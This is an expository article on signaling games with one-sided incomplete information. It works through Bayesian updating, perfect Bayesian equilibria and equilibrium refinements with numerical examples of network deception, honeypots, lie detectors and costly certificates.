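# Signaling games with one-sided incomplete information, and their use in modelling a deceptive sender

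## How a two-stage signaling game works

A signaling game is a mathematical model of two players in which one, the sender, knows something that the other, the receiver, does not. The sender moves first by sending a message. The receiver sees the message but not the information, forms a belief about that information, and acts. Economists developed the model in the 1970s and 1980s to study how job applicants, sellers and firms convey what they know. Researchers in network security later adopted it because an attacker who poses as an ordinary user is a sender, and so is a defender who presents a decoy computer as a real one. Each sends a message that may be false and gains if the other side acts on a wrong belief.

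Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, find three features in every kind of deception: one party knows more than the other, the parties move in sequence, and each follows its own incentives. A signaling game has all three. The standard version gives the receiver no way to detect a lie, so Pawlick and colleagues add a detector that issues an alert with one probability when the message is false and another when it is true.

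### The order of play

Huang and Zhu (2018), in *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception*, lay the game out in four steps.

1. Chance draws the sender's type, written θ, from a list of possible types. Both players know the probability p(θ) of each type, which is the prior.
2. The sender sees θ and chooses a message m.
3. The receiver sees m, but not θ, and chooses an action a.
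4. Both players collect payoffs, which may depend on θ, m and a.

The game has two stages, the sender's and the receiver's, because no player makes a decision in the chance move or at the last step.

In one example, a user of a computer system can request higher access privileges or do nothing, and the defender can permit or restrict. If the user is legitimate, permitting the request benefits both sides and restricting it harms both. If the user is an attacker, permitting the request gives the attacker a gain and the defender an equal loss, and restricting it reverses the signs of both payoffs. The defender would like to treat the two types of user differently, but both can make the same request.

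The message here is an act with its own consequences, but in some signaling games it is only words. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) defines cheap talk as a signaling game in which the message has no direct effect on payoffs, and the model by Pawlick and colleagues is of this kind. In such a game, a false message affects the sender's payoff only through what the receiver does next.

"One-sided incomplete information" means that only the receiver lacks information about the other player; the receiver has no private information of its own. Both players know the possible types, the prior, the available messages and actions, and the payoffs for each type, so the sender can work out what the receiver would do under any given belief. Huang and Zhu also study a defender who may be highly or poorly trained, with the attacker unable to tell which. Both sides then need beliefs about each other,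 and a signaling game no longer fits. If the sender has only one possible type, nothing is hidden and the game becomes a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves and a follower responds. Attackers and defenders in real networks often both hide things, so one-sidedness is a substantial assumption, and anyone who builds such a model should be able to explain why the receiver has no private information.

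### How a chance move makes the game solvable

Games with missing information are hard to analyse because they lead to an infinite regress of expectations, as Harsanyi (1967) describes in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. Suppose that two players do not know each other's payoffs. What the first does depends on what he expects the second to want, on what he expects the second to think he wants, and so on without end. Writing this down directly requires probability distributions over probability distributions, at every level.

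Harsanyi dealt with incomplete information by adding a lottery at the start of the game. Chance draws a "type" for each player, meaning a bundle of relevant characteristics, from one joint distribution that everybody knows. Each player then sees only his own type. Because the lottery is part of the rules, the players know all the rules and lack only part of the lottery's result. This turns a game of incomplete information into one of complete but imperfect information, which ordinary methods can analyse. The receiver is now like a card player who knows the deck but not the opponent's hand.

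Harsanyi also interprets the lottery as chance drawing the players themselves from a population containing several types of people, so it need not be an event that anyone could have watched. This is the natural interpretation in security. If 30% of the users who reach a login page are malicious, each user who arrives is a draw from that population.

A type can represent a player's capabilities as well as its intentions. Players may not know each other's tastes, the physical results of an action, or which actions an opponent has available, and Harsanyi reduces all three kinds of uncertainty to uncertainty about payoffs. For instance, an attacker who lacks a tool is equivalent to one who has it but would get a terrible payoff from using it.

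The construction assumes that the players share a common prior. According to lecture notes from Ohio State University, Harsanyi's reason was that apparent differences in prior beliefs should come from differences in information that the model has left out, and should be modelled that way. This is reasonable in theory but harder for a security team to apply, because the team has to estimate the prior and then assume that the attacker has the same one. Huang and Zhu suggest using historical data, or equal probabilities where there is none. The calculation below gives some idea of how much the results depend on that choice.

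### What counts as a strategy

A pure strategy for the sender assigns one message to each type. With two types and two messages, there are four pure strategies: tell the truth, always say the opposite, always send one message, or always send the other. A pure strategy for the receiver assigns one action to each message, so with two messages and two actions there are again four. If the receiver also sees whether a detector has given an alert, there are four possible observations and sixteen pure strategies.

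A mixed strategy specifies the probability, written σ(m | θ), that a sender of type θ sends message m. For example, a malicious user who says "benign" four times in five has σ("benign" | malicious) = 0.8.

The sender's strategy covers every type, including those that chance did not draw, because the receiver, unlike the sender, doesn't know which type was drawn. The receiver can interpret a message only by comparing how often each type would have sent it.

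### Updating on a message

Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the receiver's probability for each type after the message:

μ(θ | m) = p(θ) σ(m | θ) ÷ [the sum of p(θ′) σ(m | θ′) over all types θ′]

The numerator is the probability that the sender is of type θ and sends m, and the denominator is the probability that the sender sends m, whatever its type.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 users, or 30%, are malicious. Malicious users say "benign" 80% of the time, and benign users always say it. The message therefore comes from 240 malicious users and all 700 benign users, so about 26% of the 940 senders are malicious. Seeing the message lowers the receiver's probability that the sender is malicious from 30% to about 26%.

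That shift is small because nearly everyone sends the message. The remaining 60 users admit to being malicious, and the receiver's probability that they are malicious rises to 100%. Averaged over all users, the posterior is still 30%, so a receiver who updates correctly is never fooled on average. The receiver is still deceived in individual cases, assigning only a 26% probability of being malicious to each of the 240 malicious users who don't admit it.

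### Updating on an alert

Now add a detector. Its true-positive rate β is the probability of an alert when the message is a lie, and its false-positive rate α is the probability of an alert when the message is honest. Pawlick and colleagues have the receiver apply Bayes' rule to the message and then apply it again, with the result as the new starting point, to the detector's output e:

μ(θ | m, e) = μ(θ | m) λ(e | θ, m) ÷ [the sum of μ(θ′ | m) λ(e | θ′, m) over all types θ′]

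Here λ(e | θ, m) is the probability of output e when a sender of type θ sends m. The probability of an alert is β if the message is a lie and α if it is honest, so the probability of silence is 1 − β or 1 − α, respectively.

Suppose the detector gives an alert for 90% of liars (β = 0.9) and 30% of honest users (α = 0.3). Among the 940 users who said "benign", it gives an alert for 216 of the 240 liars and 210 of the 700 honest users. An alert therefore raises the probability of malice from 26% to 216 ÷ 426, about 51%. The detector stays silent for 24 liars and 490 honest users, so silence lowers the probability to 24 ÷ 514, about 5%. The probability after an alert is only 51% because honest users outnumber liars by almost three to one, so there are nearly as many false alerts as correct ones.

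The same calculation is shorter in odds. The prior odds of malice are 3 to 7. The message multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 1, because malicious users send it 0.8 times as often as benign ones. An alert multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.3, which is 3, and silence by 0.1 ÷ 0.7, which is one seventh. Laid out this way, the ingredients have visibly different origins. An engineer can estimate the detector's factor of 3 by running the detector on known lies and known truths. No such test yields the 0.8. That number is the receiver's opinion about how malicious users behave, and the posterior changes when the opinion does:

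| Share of malicious users whom the receiver expects to say "benign" | Probability of malice after "benign" | After "benign" and an alert | After "benign" and silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 56% | 6% |
| 80% | 26% | 51% | 5% |
| 50% | 18% | 39% | 3% |
| 20% | 8% | 20% | 1% |

The prior, the message and the detector are the same in every row. If the receiver blocks a user whose probability of malice exceeds one half, an alert leads to a block only in the top two rows. A receiver convinced that malicious users never say "benign" does even worse. After that message, it assigns malice a probability of zero, which no alert can raise because any multiple of zero is zero, so it treats every alert as a false positive.

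The prior calls for similar caution. If malicious users say "benign" 80% of the time, changing the prior probabilities of the two types from 30% and 70% to 50% each raises the posterior after an alert from 51% to 71%. Equal probabilities may be sensible when the true proportions are unknown, but they substantially affect the answer.

Huang and Zhu point out that when the players meet only once, the receiver sees a single message and never the sender's mixed strategy, so the receiver cannot plug that strategy into Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule enters the theory as a consistency requirement, under which the strategy the receiver attributes to the sender must be the one the sender has reason to use.

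Two-step updating also appears in models outside security. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026) studies a monopolist facing a series of potential competitors who do not know its type. In each period, the competitors update their beliefs first on the firms' actions and then on a public signal. When a competitor stays out of the market, they update on the signal alone.

### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

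A solution to the game has to pin down three things together: what the sender does, what the receiver does, and what the receiver believes. The usual solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs that meets these requirements:

1. For each type, the sender's strategy gives that type the highest expected payoff available, given how the receiver responds to each message.
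2. After each message, the receiver's action gives the highest expected payoff available, given the receiver's belief after that message.
3. The belief after a message follows from the prior and the sender's equilibrium strategy by Bayes' rule, wherever Bayes' rule applies.

With a detector in the game, "after each message" becomes "after each combination of message and detector output".

The requirement on the receiver also applies to messages that nobody sends. A Nash equilibrium requires only that each strategy be a best reply to the other, so the receiver could deter the sender from some messages by threatening a response that would also hurt the receiver. According to *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole named perfect Bayesian equilibrium and introduced it for games with many stages, each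 structured like a simple signaling game.

The requirements are circular because the receiver's belief depends on the sender's strategy, which depends on the receiver's response, which depends on that belief. The usual way to solve a small game is to guess a strategy for the sender, work out the beliefs and responses that follow, and check whether any type of sender would want to do something else.

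The population above fails this check. Suppose there is no detector, and a user of either type gets 1 if admitted and 0 otherwise, while the receiver gets 1 for admitting a benign user or blocking a malicious one and 0 for a mistake. The receiver then blocks when the probability that the user is malicious is above one half. That probability is 26% after "benign", so the receiver admits, and 100% after "malicious", so the receiver blocks. The one in five malicious users who say "malicious" therefore get 0, but would get 1 by saying "benign". A sender mixes in equilibrium only when every message in the mixture gives the same expected payoff, so these payoffs do not support the 80% figure used to illustrate the arithmetic.

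If every malicious user says "benign", the message leaves the probability at 30%, so the receiver admits everyone. No user can do better by changing their message, so this is an equilibrium.

### Separating, pooling and partially separating equilibria

Equilibria fall into three classes according to how much the message reveals. In a separating equilibrium, different types send different messages, and the receiver learns the type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same message, or the same mixture of messages, and the receiver learns nothing. In a partially separating equilibrium, the types' messages overlap without being the same, so the message shifts the receiver's belief but leaves some doubt. Some authors call this last class "semi-separating" or "hybrid".

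The classic separating equilibrium comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Suppose half of all workers produce 1 unit for an employer and half produce 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. Education does not change what either group produces, but each unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 1/2. The employer believes that anyone with at least t units of schooling is worth 2 and anyone with less is worth 1, and pays accordingly. Less productive workers get no schooling if 1 > 2 − t, or t > 1. More productive workers get exactly t units if 2 − t/2 > 1, or t < 2. For any t between 1 and 2, the workers therefore sort themselves as the employer expected. Spence called such beliefs self-confirming. There are infinitely many of these equilibria, and a higher t raises the productive workers' schooling costs without sorting the workers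 any better.

Separation works here because one type can send the message more easily than the other. Spence calls this a critical assumption because if it fails, everyone responds to the wage schedule in the same way. In the game of malicious and benign users, saying "benign" takes no effort for either type. A malicious user will copy the benign users if an honest message would expose him, so no separating equilibrium exists.

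The same job market has pooling equilibria. Suppose the employer believes that workers with little schooling are an even mix of more and less productive workers, and that only schooling above some t greater than 1 identifies the more productive ones. The wage without schooling is then 1.5, and no worker gains by studying, so none does. In cheap talk, pooling is always possible. According to the lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, every such game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Informative equilibria require the sender's and receiver's interests to overlap somewhat.

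In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the paper behind the modern theory of cheap talk, Crawford and Sobel (1982) model a sender whose interests only partly overlap with the receiver's. The sender knows a number, such as the quality of a product. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible numbers into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true one, so types pool within an interval and separate across intervals.

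Partial separation can also be useless to the receiver, because messages can change the receiver's beliefs without changing its actions. If the malicious share of users rises to 60%, and three quarters of the malicious users say "benign" along with all the benign ones, the probability of malice is 45 ÷ 85, or about 53%, after "benign" and 100% after "malicious". The receiver blocks in both cases, so no user can do better by switching messages, and this too is an equilibrium.

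For partial separation with two types, Pawlick and colleagues require that the two types' probabilities of sending a given message be unequal and not add up to 1. Taken literally, this excludes a sender who says "benign" with probability 0.3 as one type and 0.7 as the other. That strategy should count as partially separating, because the message reveals some but not all information about the sender's type.

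### Beliefs after a message that no type sends

Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the message. If no type sends a message in equilibrium, the message is off-path and its probability is zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The receiver still needs a belief, because a sender deciding whether to deviate has to consider how the receiver would react. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) distinguishes the strategies under which every message has positive probability. Bayes' rule fixes every belief for those strategies, but for the others the definition of equilibrium allows any belief after an unsent message.

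This freedom can decide the outcome. Suppose again that 60% of users are malicious, and that all users say "benign". The receiver learns nothing from the message and blocks everyone. If the receiver believes that a user who says "malicious" is probably malicious, it would block that user too, so nobody gains by switching and the equilibrium stands. If it believes that such a user is more likely benign, it would let the user in, so everyone would switch and this is no longer an equilibrium. Behavior in the equilibrium can't show which belief is correct, because nobody sends the message. Spence noticed the same thing in the job market. When no worker acquires schooling, the employer never sees data that could contradict its opinion about schooled workers. Spence calls this confirmation in a "somewhat degenerate, but perfectly acceptable, sense".

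Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, trace the large number of equilibria in signaling games to these free beliefs, and propose restrictions that eliminate the implausible ones. Under the best known, the intuitive criterion, the receiver rules out any type that could not gain from the unexpected message however favourably the receiver responded, provided that some other type could. This eliminates the pooling equilibrium at a wage of 1.5 in Spence's market. A less productive worker who got 0.8 units of schooling would net at most 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, which is less than the pooling wage, while a more productive worker could net 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. An employer who sees 0.8 units of schooling should therefore conclude that the worker is productive, which gives productive workers a reason to abandon the pooling equilibrium. The criterion does not help with the blocked users,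 because both types would gain equally from being let in and the receiver can exclude neither. When lying is free, there is often no difference in cost between the types that the receiver could use to tell them apart.

An older remedy, sequential equilibrium, assumes that players occasionally slip, so that every message has a tiny positive probability, and then lets the probability of a slip shrink to zero. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) uses it to determine what a trader should infer from a price that nobody was supposed to quote. In a plain signaling game, however, every perfect Bayesian equilibrium is also a sequential equilibrium, as *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) notes. This is because some pattern of slips can support any belief about an unexpected message. For example, if benign users say "malicious" by mistake with probability ε and malicious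 users do so with probability kε, the posterior probability of malice is 0.6k ÷ (0.6k + 0.4), which doesn't depend on ε. It is 90% when k = 6 and 20% when k = 1/6.

*Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) makes the more radical proposal that a solution should not prescribe an action at an unreached point of the game if only particular, arbitrary beliefs would justify it. Blocking everyone who says "malicious" seems to be such an action if nobody ever says it.

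The theory of slips does help with a further problem, which is what the receiver should believe when an alert follows an off-path message. The definition by Pawlick and colleagues lets the receiver hold any belief after an off-path message with an alert, and any unrelated belief after the same message without one, even though the receiver knows how the detector works. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* requires all off-path beliefs to come from one common pattern of slips, whatever separate signal the receiver has seen, and the same rule applies to detectors. Suppose that, before checking for an alert, the receiver gives a 60% probability of malice to a user who unexpectedly says "malicious". This number is a free choice, but it determines the two beliefs that follow. With β = 0.9 and α = 0.3 as before, an alert suggests that the user is lying and is therefore benign, so the probability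 of malice must fall to 33%. Without an alert, it must rise to 91%.

Restrictions on beliefs after unexpected (off-path) messages matter most when a signal amounts to proof. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which leaves beliefs after unexpected disclosures unrestricted, from a stronger form, which requires the receiver to accept evidence that rules a possibility out even when the disclosure was unexpected. An alert from a detector with no false positives is such evidence, because it proves that the message is a lie. Under the weak form, a modeller could still have the receiver disregard this proof after an off-path message, and could sustain an equilibrium that way.

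## Setting up and solving a game in which lies cannot be detected

To see what the detector of Pawlick and colleagues changes, one first has to solve the game without it.

### Writing down the game

The modeller specifies the types and their prior, the messages, the actions, and a payoff to each player for every combination of type, message and action. With two types, two messages and two actions there are sixteen payoffs, or eight different ones if messages are cheap talk, and some need to be chosen more carefully than others.

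When the receiver has two actions, its payoffs matter only because they set a threshold. Suppose that, compared with holding back, acting gains the receiver G against one type of sender and loses it L against the other. The receiver acts as long as the probability it assigns to the harmful type is below G ÷ (G + L), so the modeller only has to get the ratio of G to L right. For the sender, the modeller often needs to know only which response each type prefers. The sizes of the sender's payoffs matter when the receiver randomizes, because they then determine how often it takes each action.

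It also matters whether every type could actually send every message. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*, object that most security models let the defender decide how every machine behaves, although a real server's activity depends on its workload. In their model, only the decoys choose a message.

### Searching for equilibria

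A teaching handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Finding PBE in Signaling Games*, breaks the guess-and-check method for small games into steps, roughly as follows:

1. Pick a class of equilibrium and propose a message, or a mixture of messages, for each type. Skip any message that is worse for a type than another message whatever the receiver does.
2. Use Bayes' rule to work out the receiver's belief after each message that some type sends. Leave the belief after an unsent message as an unknown, say x.
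3. Find the receiver's best action after each message, including the unsent ones, where the answer may depend on x.
4. For each type, compare the payoff from the proposed message with the payoff from every other message.
5. If no type gains by switching, record the equilibrium together with the values of x that support it. If some type gains, discard the proposal.
6. Go back and try the next proposal until none are left.

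It is easiest to start with separating equilibria, where every belief is 0% or 100%, and then try pooling equilibria, where the belief after the common message is the prior. Partially separating equilibria come last because the mixing probabilities are also unknown. With two types and two messages, there are two separating proposals, two pooling ones in pure strategies, and four in which only one type mixes. Both types may also mix. *Signaling Games and Equilibrium* (Battigalli, 2025) describes the search over pure strategies as a case-by-case form of backward induction that finds every pure equilibrium. According to lecture notes from the University of Michigan, a single pass backwards through the game tree typically isn't enough, because beliefs and strategies depend on each other.

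The search for equilibria should continue after the first one is found. In the handout's example, one type always prefers the message R, while the other gets 2 from either message once the receiver has replied. The second type can therefore separate, pool or mix in almost any proportion, and the game has equilibria of all three classes. They coexist only because the second type's payoffs are exactly tied. If R gave that type slightly more than 2, only the pooling equilibria would remain, and if it gave slightly less, only the separating one would. After solving any game, it is worth changing the payoffs slightly to see whether an equilibrium depends on a coincidence like this.

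### The honeypot game

Carroll and Grosu (2011), in *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security*, study a defender who can disguise decoy computers (honeypots) as real ones and real computers as decoys. Other papers study the second disguise, including *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*, which examines ordinary systems with planted clues that make them look like traps. Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, adapt Carroll and Grosu's model and give it numerical values. They remove the attacker's option to test a machine before attacking, and solve a separate version in which the attacker gets alerts about honeypots.

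The defender is the sender. Chance makes each machine real or a honeypot in a fixed proportion, and the defender describes it as "real" or "honeypot". Neither description directly reduces the defender's payoff. The attacker sees the description and either attacks or withdraws.

| Machine | Attacker's action | Defender gets | Attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Attack | −10 | 15 |
| Real | Withdraw | 1 | 0 |
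| Honeypot | Attack | 5 | −22 |
| Honeypot | Withdraw | 0 | 0 |

The defender gains 5 from an attack on a honeypot because it can watch the attacker at work. Pawlick and Zhu list no payoff for a honeypot that nobody attacks, but a payoff of 0 follows from their result that the defender averages 0.5 when half the machines are real and the attacker attacks none of them.

To test for a separating equilibrium, suppose first that the defender tells the truth. The attacker then attacks only the machines described as "real". The defender loses 10 on each real machine but would have gained 1 by describing it as a honeypot, so it switches. Now suppose that the defender always lies. The attacker works this out and attacks every machine described as a "honeypot", so the defender would do better to describe its real machines as real. No separating equilibrium exists, because the attacker can use any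 message that identifies the real machines to target them.

Suppose the defender pools by describing every machine as "real". The attacker learns nothing from the description. If p is the share of honeypots, the expected gain from attacking exceeds the expected loss when 15(1 − p) > 22p, which gives p < 15/37, or about 41%. The attacker attacks every machine when p is below this threshold and withdraws from every machine when p is above it.

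Each of these outcomes depends on what the attacker believes about a machine that the defender unexpectedly describes as a "honeypot". When honeypots are scarce, the attacker must believe that the chance of the machine being a honeypot is at most 15/37. Otherwise it would spare the machine, and the defender would start describing real machines that way. When honeypots are plentiful, the attacker must believe that the chance is at least 15/37. Otherwise it would attack, and the defender would use the label to lure attackers to its honeypots. The belief needed when honeypots are scarce is sensible, although it seems odd for the attacker to take the word "honeypot" as a sign that the machine is probably real. If the attacker is attacking everything, the defender gains from a label that might scare the attacker off only when the machine is real.

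There are also pooling equilibria in which the defender describes every machine as a "honeypot", with the same payoffs. Pawlick and Zhu consider only pure strategies, but a short argument covers mixed strategies too. Suppose the attacker were more likely to attack after one description than after the other. The defender would give every real machine the safer description and every honeypot the riskier one. The descriptions would then reveal the types, and the attacker would attack only the machines with the safer description, which contradicts the assumption that it was safer. So in every equilibrium the attacker is equally likely to attack after either description, even if the descriptions shift its beliefs a little.

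The attacker's action therefore depends only on the share of honeypots, and near 41% a small change in that share has a very large effect:

| Share of honeypots | Attacker's choice | Attacker's average payoff per machine | Defender's average payoff per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Attacks everything | 3.90 | −5.50 |
| 40% | Attacks everything | 0.20 | −4.00 |
| 41% | Withdraws | 0 | 0.59 |
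| 50% | Withdraws | 0 | 0.50 |

In a network of 100 machines, turning one more real machine into a honeypot raises the defender's payoff from −4.00 to 0.59 per machine. The attacker's payoff does not jump in this way, because at the threshold the attacker is indifferent between attacking and withdrawing.

Pawlick and Zhu conclude that the defender should stay as close to the threshold as possible while still deterring attacks, since an unattacked real machine is worth more than an unattacked honeypot. They also warn that a malicious attacker might accept a small loss to inflict a large one. At 41%, if the attacker attacked everything, it would lose only 0.17 per machine, while the defender would lose 4.44.

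That warning seems more important than the optimum, because the defender has to estimate the attacker's gain and loss. If the gain is 30 instead of 15, the threshold rises from 41% to 58%. A defender who falls just short of the threshold loses more than 4 per machine, but overshooting does little harm. A network with 50% honeypots deters any attacker who gains less than 22 from a real machine, and the defender gives up only 0.09 per machine compared with a network at 41%.

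Even the 0.09 depends on what the defender averages over. It is a real loss if every new honeypot replaces a working machine. If the honeypots are additional machines, the working ones are as safe and as valuable as before, and the average falls only because the defender divides by a larger number. Xu and colleagues instead divide by the number of real machines and charge the defender for each honeypot's upkeep, which is a better measure for a network that adds decoys to its existing machines.

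### When the message costs something

As in Spence's job market, a message can influence the receiver if it costs one type of sender more than the other. Suppose that 40% of sellers are genuine and 60% are fake. Any seller gains 10 if the buyer trusts it. Before meeting the buyer, a seller can obtain a certificate, which costs a genuine seller 2 and a fake one 6, perhaps because the fake has to forge documents. The buyer gains as much from trusting a genuine seller as it loses from trusting a fake one, so it trusts when the probability that the seller is genuine is above 50%, distrusts below that, and is indifferent at 50%.

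There is no separating equilibrium. If only genuine sellers bought the certificate, the buyer would trust every certificate, so a fake seller could buy one and net 10 − 6 = 4 instead of 0. If only fake sellers bought it, they would be paying for something that identified them as fake, so they would do better without it. Pooling on the certificate also fails. If every seller has one, the probability that a seller is genuine stays at 40%, so the buyer trusts nobody and sellers do better not buying it.

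Pooling on no certificate is an equilibrium. The buyer trusts nobody, and every seller gets 0. A genuine seller would buy a certificate if the chance of being trusted were above 20%, since 10 × 0.2 = 2, so the equilibrium requires the buyer to trust an unexpected certificate at most 20% of the time. The buyer will do so if, for example, it believes the holder is more likely to be fake than genuine.

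The remaining possibility is partial separation. The two types can't both mix, because a chance of being trusted that makes a genuine seller indifferent is too low to make buying the certificate worthwhile for a fake. In the proposal that works, every genuine seller buys the certificate and fakes buy it with some probability f. A seller without a certificate must then be fake and gets 0.

Fakes will mix only if a certificate also gives them 0 on average. If the buyer trusts certificates with probability t, this means 10t − 6 = 0, so t = 0.6. The buyer will mix only if a certificate leaves it exactly indifferent:

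0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6f) = 0.5, so f = 2/3.

Fakes therefore buy the certificate two thirds of the time, and buyers trust it 60% of the time. Genuine sellers get 10 × 0.6 − 2 = 4, which is better than going without, so no type wants to switch. Because both messages are used, the equilibrium needs no off-path belief. Out of 1,000 sellers, 400 genuine ones and 400 fakes hold certificates, and 200 fakes do not. The buyer can safely dismiss the 200 without certificates, but each of the other 800 is equally likely to be genuine or fake.

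Each side's mixing probability is set by the other side's payoffs, so the effects of a change are easy to get wrong. Suppose the authorities make forgery harder, so that a certificate costs a fake 8. Fakes still buy one with probability f = 2/3, because f depends only on the prior and the buyer's threshold, but the buyer now trusts certificates 80% of the time. Fakes stop buying only when the cost reaches 10, the full value of being trusted. Forgery does fall if the buyer becomes more cautious. If the buyer requires an 80% probability that the seller is genuine, f falls to 1/6, while at the original forgery cost the buyer still trusts certificates 60% of the time.

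In this model, the certificate costs a fake sender the same amount whatever the sender is hiding. A cost that grows with the size of the lie requires a different model.

Costs change the honeypot game in a similar way. In the model by Xu and colleagues, the message is how busy a machine looks. Real machines look busy at a fixed rate that the defender can't change, and a honeypot can look busy at some expense. To see the effect, suppose that 60% of real machines look busy. An attack on a honeypot earns the defender 10 if it looks busy and 4 if it looks quiet, and looking busy costs it 1. The attacker gains 12 from a busy real machine and 8 from a quiet one, loses on a honeypot whatever the defender gains, and pays 2 for each attack. Their formulas then give three ranges:

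| Share of honeypots | What honeypots do | Attacks on busy-looking machines | Attacks on quiet-looking machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Always look busy | 100% | 100% |
| 33% to 47% | Mix | 50% | 100% |
| Above 47% | Mix | 10% | 0% |

The attacker now responds to the message, and attacks fall in stages but never stop altogether. If the attacker left busy-looking machines alone, honeypots would stop disguising themselves as busy, every busy-looking machine would be real, and the attacker would start attacking them again. The remaining 10% attack rate is just enough to offset what a honeypot loses by looking busy, since its expected gain from being attacked is 10 × 0.1 and the disguise takes 1 from its payoff. The complete deterrence in Pawlick and Zhu's game therefore depends on the assumption that disguises are free and available to every machine.

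### Choosing among several equilibria

The certificate game has two kinds of equilibrium, one in which nobody holds a certificate and one in which most sellers do. The model alone does not determine which to expect. A modeller can report both, and should if there is no good reason to prefer one. Otherwise, the usual approach is to check whether the off-path beliefs are credible.

Cho and Kreps illustrated their intuitive criterion with a story about breakfast. A sender, who is surly with probability 90% and a wimp with probability 10%, chooses beer or quiche while a bully watches. The bully then decides whether to duel. In the version in lecture notes from the University of Oslo, the sender gets 1 for eating its favourite breakfast, which is beer for the surly type and quiche for the wimp, and another 2 for avoiding a duel. The bully gets 1 for duelling a wimp, −1 for duelling a surly opponent,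 and 0 for not duelling.

In one pooling equilibrium, both types drink beer. The bully thinks the sender is probably surly, so the bully stays away, but would duel anyone who ate quiche. In the other, both types eat quiche, and the bully would duel anyone who drank beer. Dueling a beer drinker requires the bully to believe the drinker is at least 50% likely to be a wimp.

The criterion rules out this belief. In the quiche equilibrium, the wimp gets 3 and could get at most 2 from beer, while the surly type gets 2 and could get 3 from beer. Only the surly type could gain by switching, so the bully should conclude that a beer drinker is surly and not duel. The surly type then gains by switching to beer, so the quiche equilibrium fails. The beer equilibrium passes because only the wimp could gain by switching from it, so the bully is right to duel anyone who eats quiche.

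In the certificate game, the same test rules out neither type of seller. If the buyer were sure to trust an unexpected certificate, a genuine seller would net 8 and a fake 4, so both could gain. Wolitzky (2024), in *Signaling Games*, traces a stricter test, called D1, to Banks and Sobel. It rules out a type as the sender of an unexpected signal if some other type would gain in every case where the first would at least break even. A fake breaks even when the buyer trusts certificates 60% of the time, and a genuine seller is well ahead at that rate. The buyer should therefore attribute an unexpected certificate to a genuine seller and trust it, which rules out the equilibrium without certificates.

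Neither test rules out any equilibrium outcome when messages are free. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* repeats Joseph Farrell's argument that every cheap-talk outcome has a "noisy" version in which the sender uses all the messages. The defender in the honeypot game, for example, could describe each machine by tossing a coin. The attacker would learn nothing and behave as before, but no message would be unexpected, so a restriction on beliefs after unexpected messages would not apply. This limitation matters a lot in cheap-talk games where the players have some interests in common, but it hardly matters in the honeypot game, where all the equilibria at a given share of honeypots lead to the same attacks and payoffs, apart from the exact tie at 15/37.

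The intuitive criterion also has a problem when messages are costly, which Cho and Kreps attributed to Joseph Stiglitz. In a version of Spence's job market, less productive workers produce 1 and pay 1 per unit of schooling, more productive workers produce 2 and pay 1/2 per unit, and only 10% of workers are the less productive type. If nobody studies, everyone earns the average of 1.9. The intuitive criterion rules out this outcome and selects one that is worse for every worker, in which the more productive take one unit of schooling and net 1.5 while the less productive get 1.

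The criterion rejects the pooling equilibrium for the same reason as when the two types were equally common. Only a productive worker could gain by taking 0.15 units of schooling, netting up to 1.925 instead of 1.9, while an unproductive worker would net at most 1.85. The employer should therefore pay 2 to anyone who takes it. Stiglitz's objection is that the employer should then also conclude that workers with no schooling are unproductive and pay them 1. Those workers would take 0.15 units too, since 1.85 is better than 1. The employer would again pay everyone 1.9, and a productive worker would net 1.825, less than the original 1.9. The criterion changes the employer's belief about the unexpected message but not the belief about the usual one, although the two can't both be right.

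*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* responds by comparing whole equilibria. Suppose the players are in one equilibrium, and call another the challenger. The challenger is "more persuasive" if it has a message for which all the senders who use it in the challenger would end up switching, with at least one strictly better off. Some may prefer the challenger from the start, while others may switch only once the first group has left and the receiver has noticed. With 10% unproductive workers, the equilibrium without schooling wins because everyone prefers it. The separating equilibrium wins only when more than half the workers are unproductive, which is when productive workers would rather pay for schooling than accept the average wage.

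An example with three types shows how the second group comes to switch. Workers produce 1, 2 or 3, and make up 35%, 20% and 45% of the total. If nobody studies, all earn 2.10. In the challenger equilibrium, the middle and top types both take about 1.69 units of schooling, enough to keep the bottom type from copying them. (The paper prints 1.1, but its payoffs imply 1.69, and at 1.1 the bottom type would copy.) The top type nets 2.13 and prefers to switch, while the middle type nets only 1.85 and would rather stay unschooled at 2.10. But once the top type has left, a worker without schooling must be middle or bottom, so the wage falls to 1.36 and the middle type switches too.

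The method also works with free messages, because it does not require any message to be unexpected. In one of its examples, each type of sender gets 3 if the receiver learns its type and 2 if the receiver learns nothing, and the method selects the equilibrium in which the sender tells the truth. If the sender gets only 1 when the receiver learns its type, the method selects the equilibrium in which the messages carry no information. In the certificate game, it favours the equilibrium with certificates, where genuine sellers get 4 instead of 0 and fakes lose nothing.

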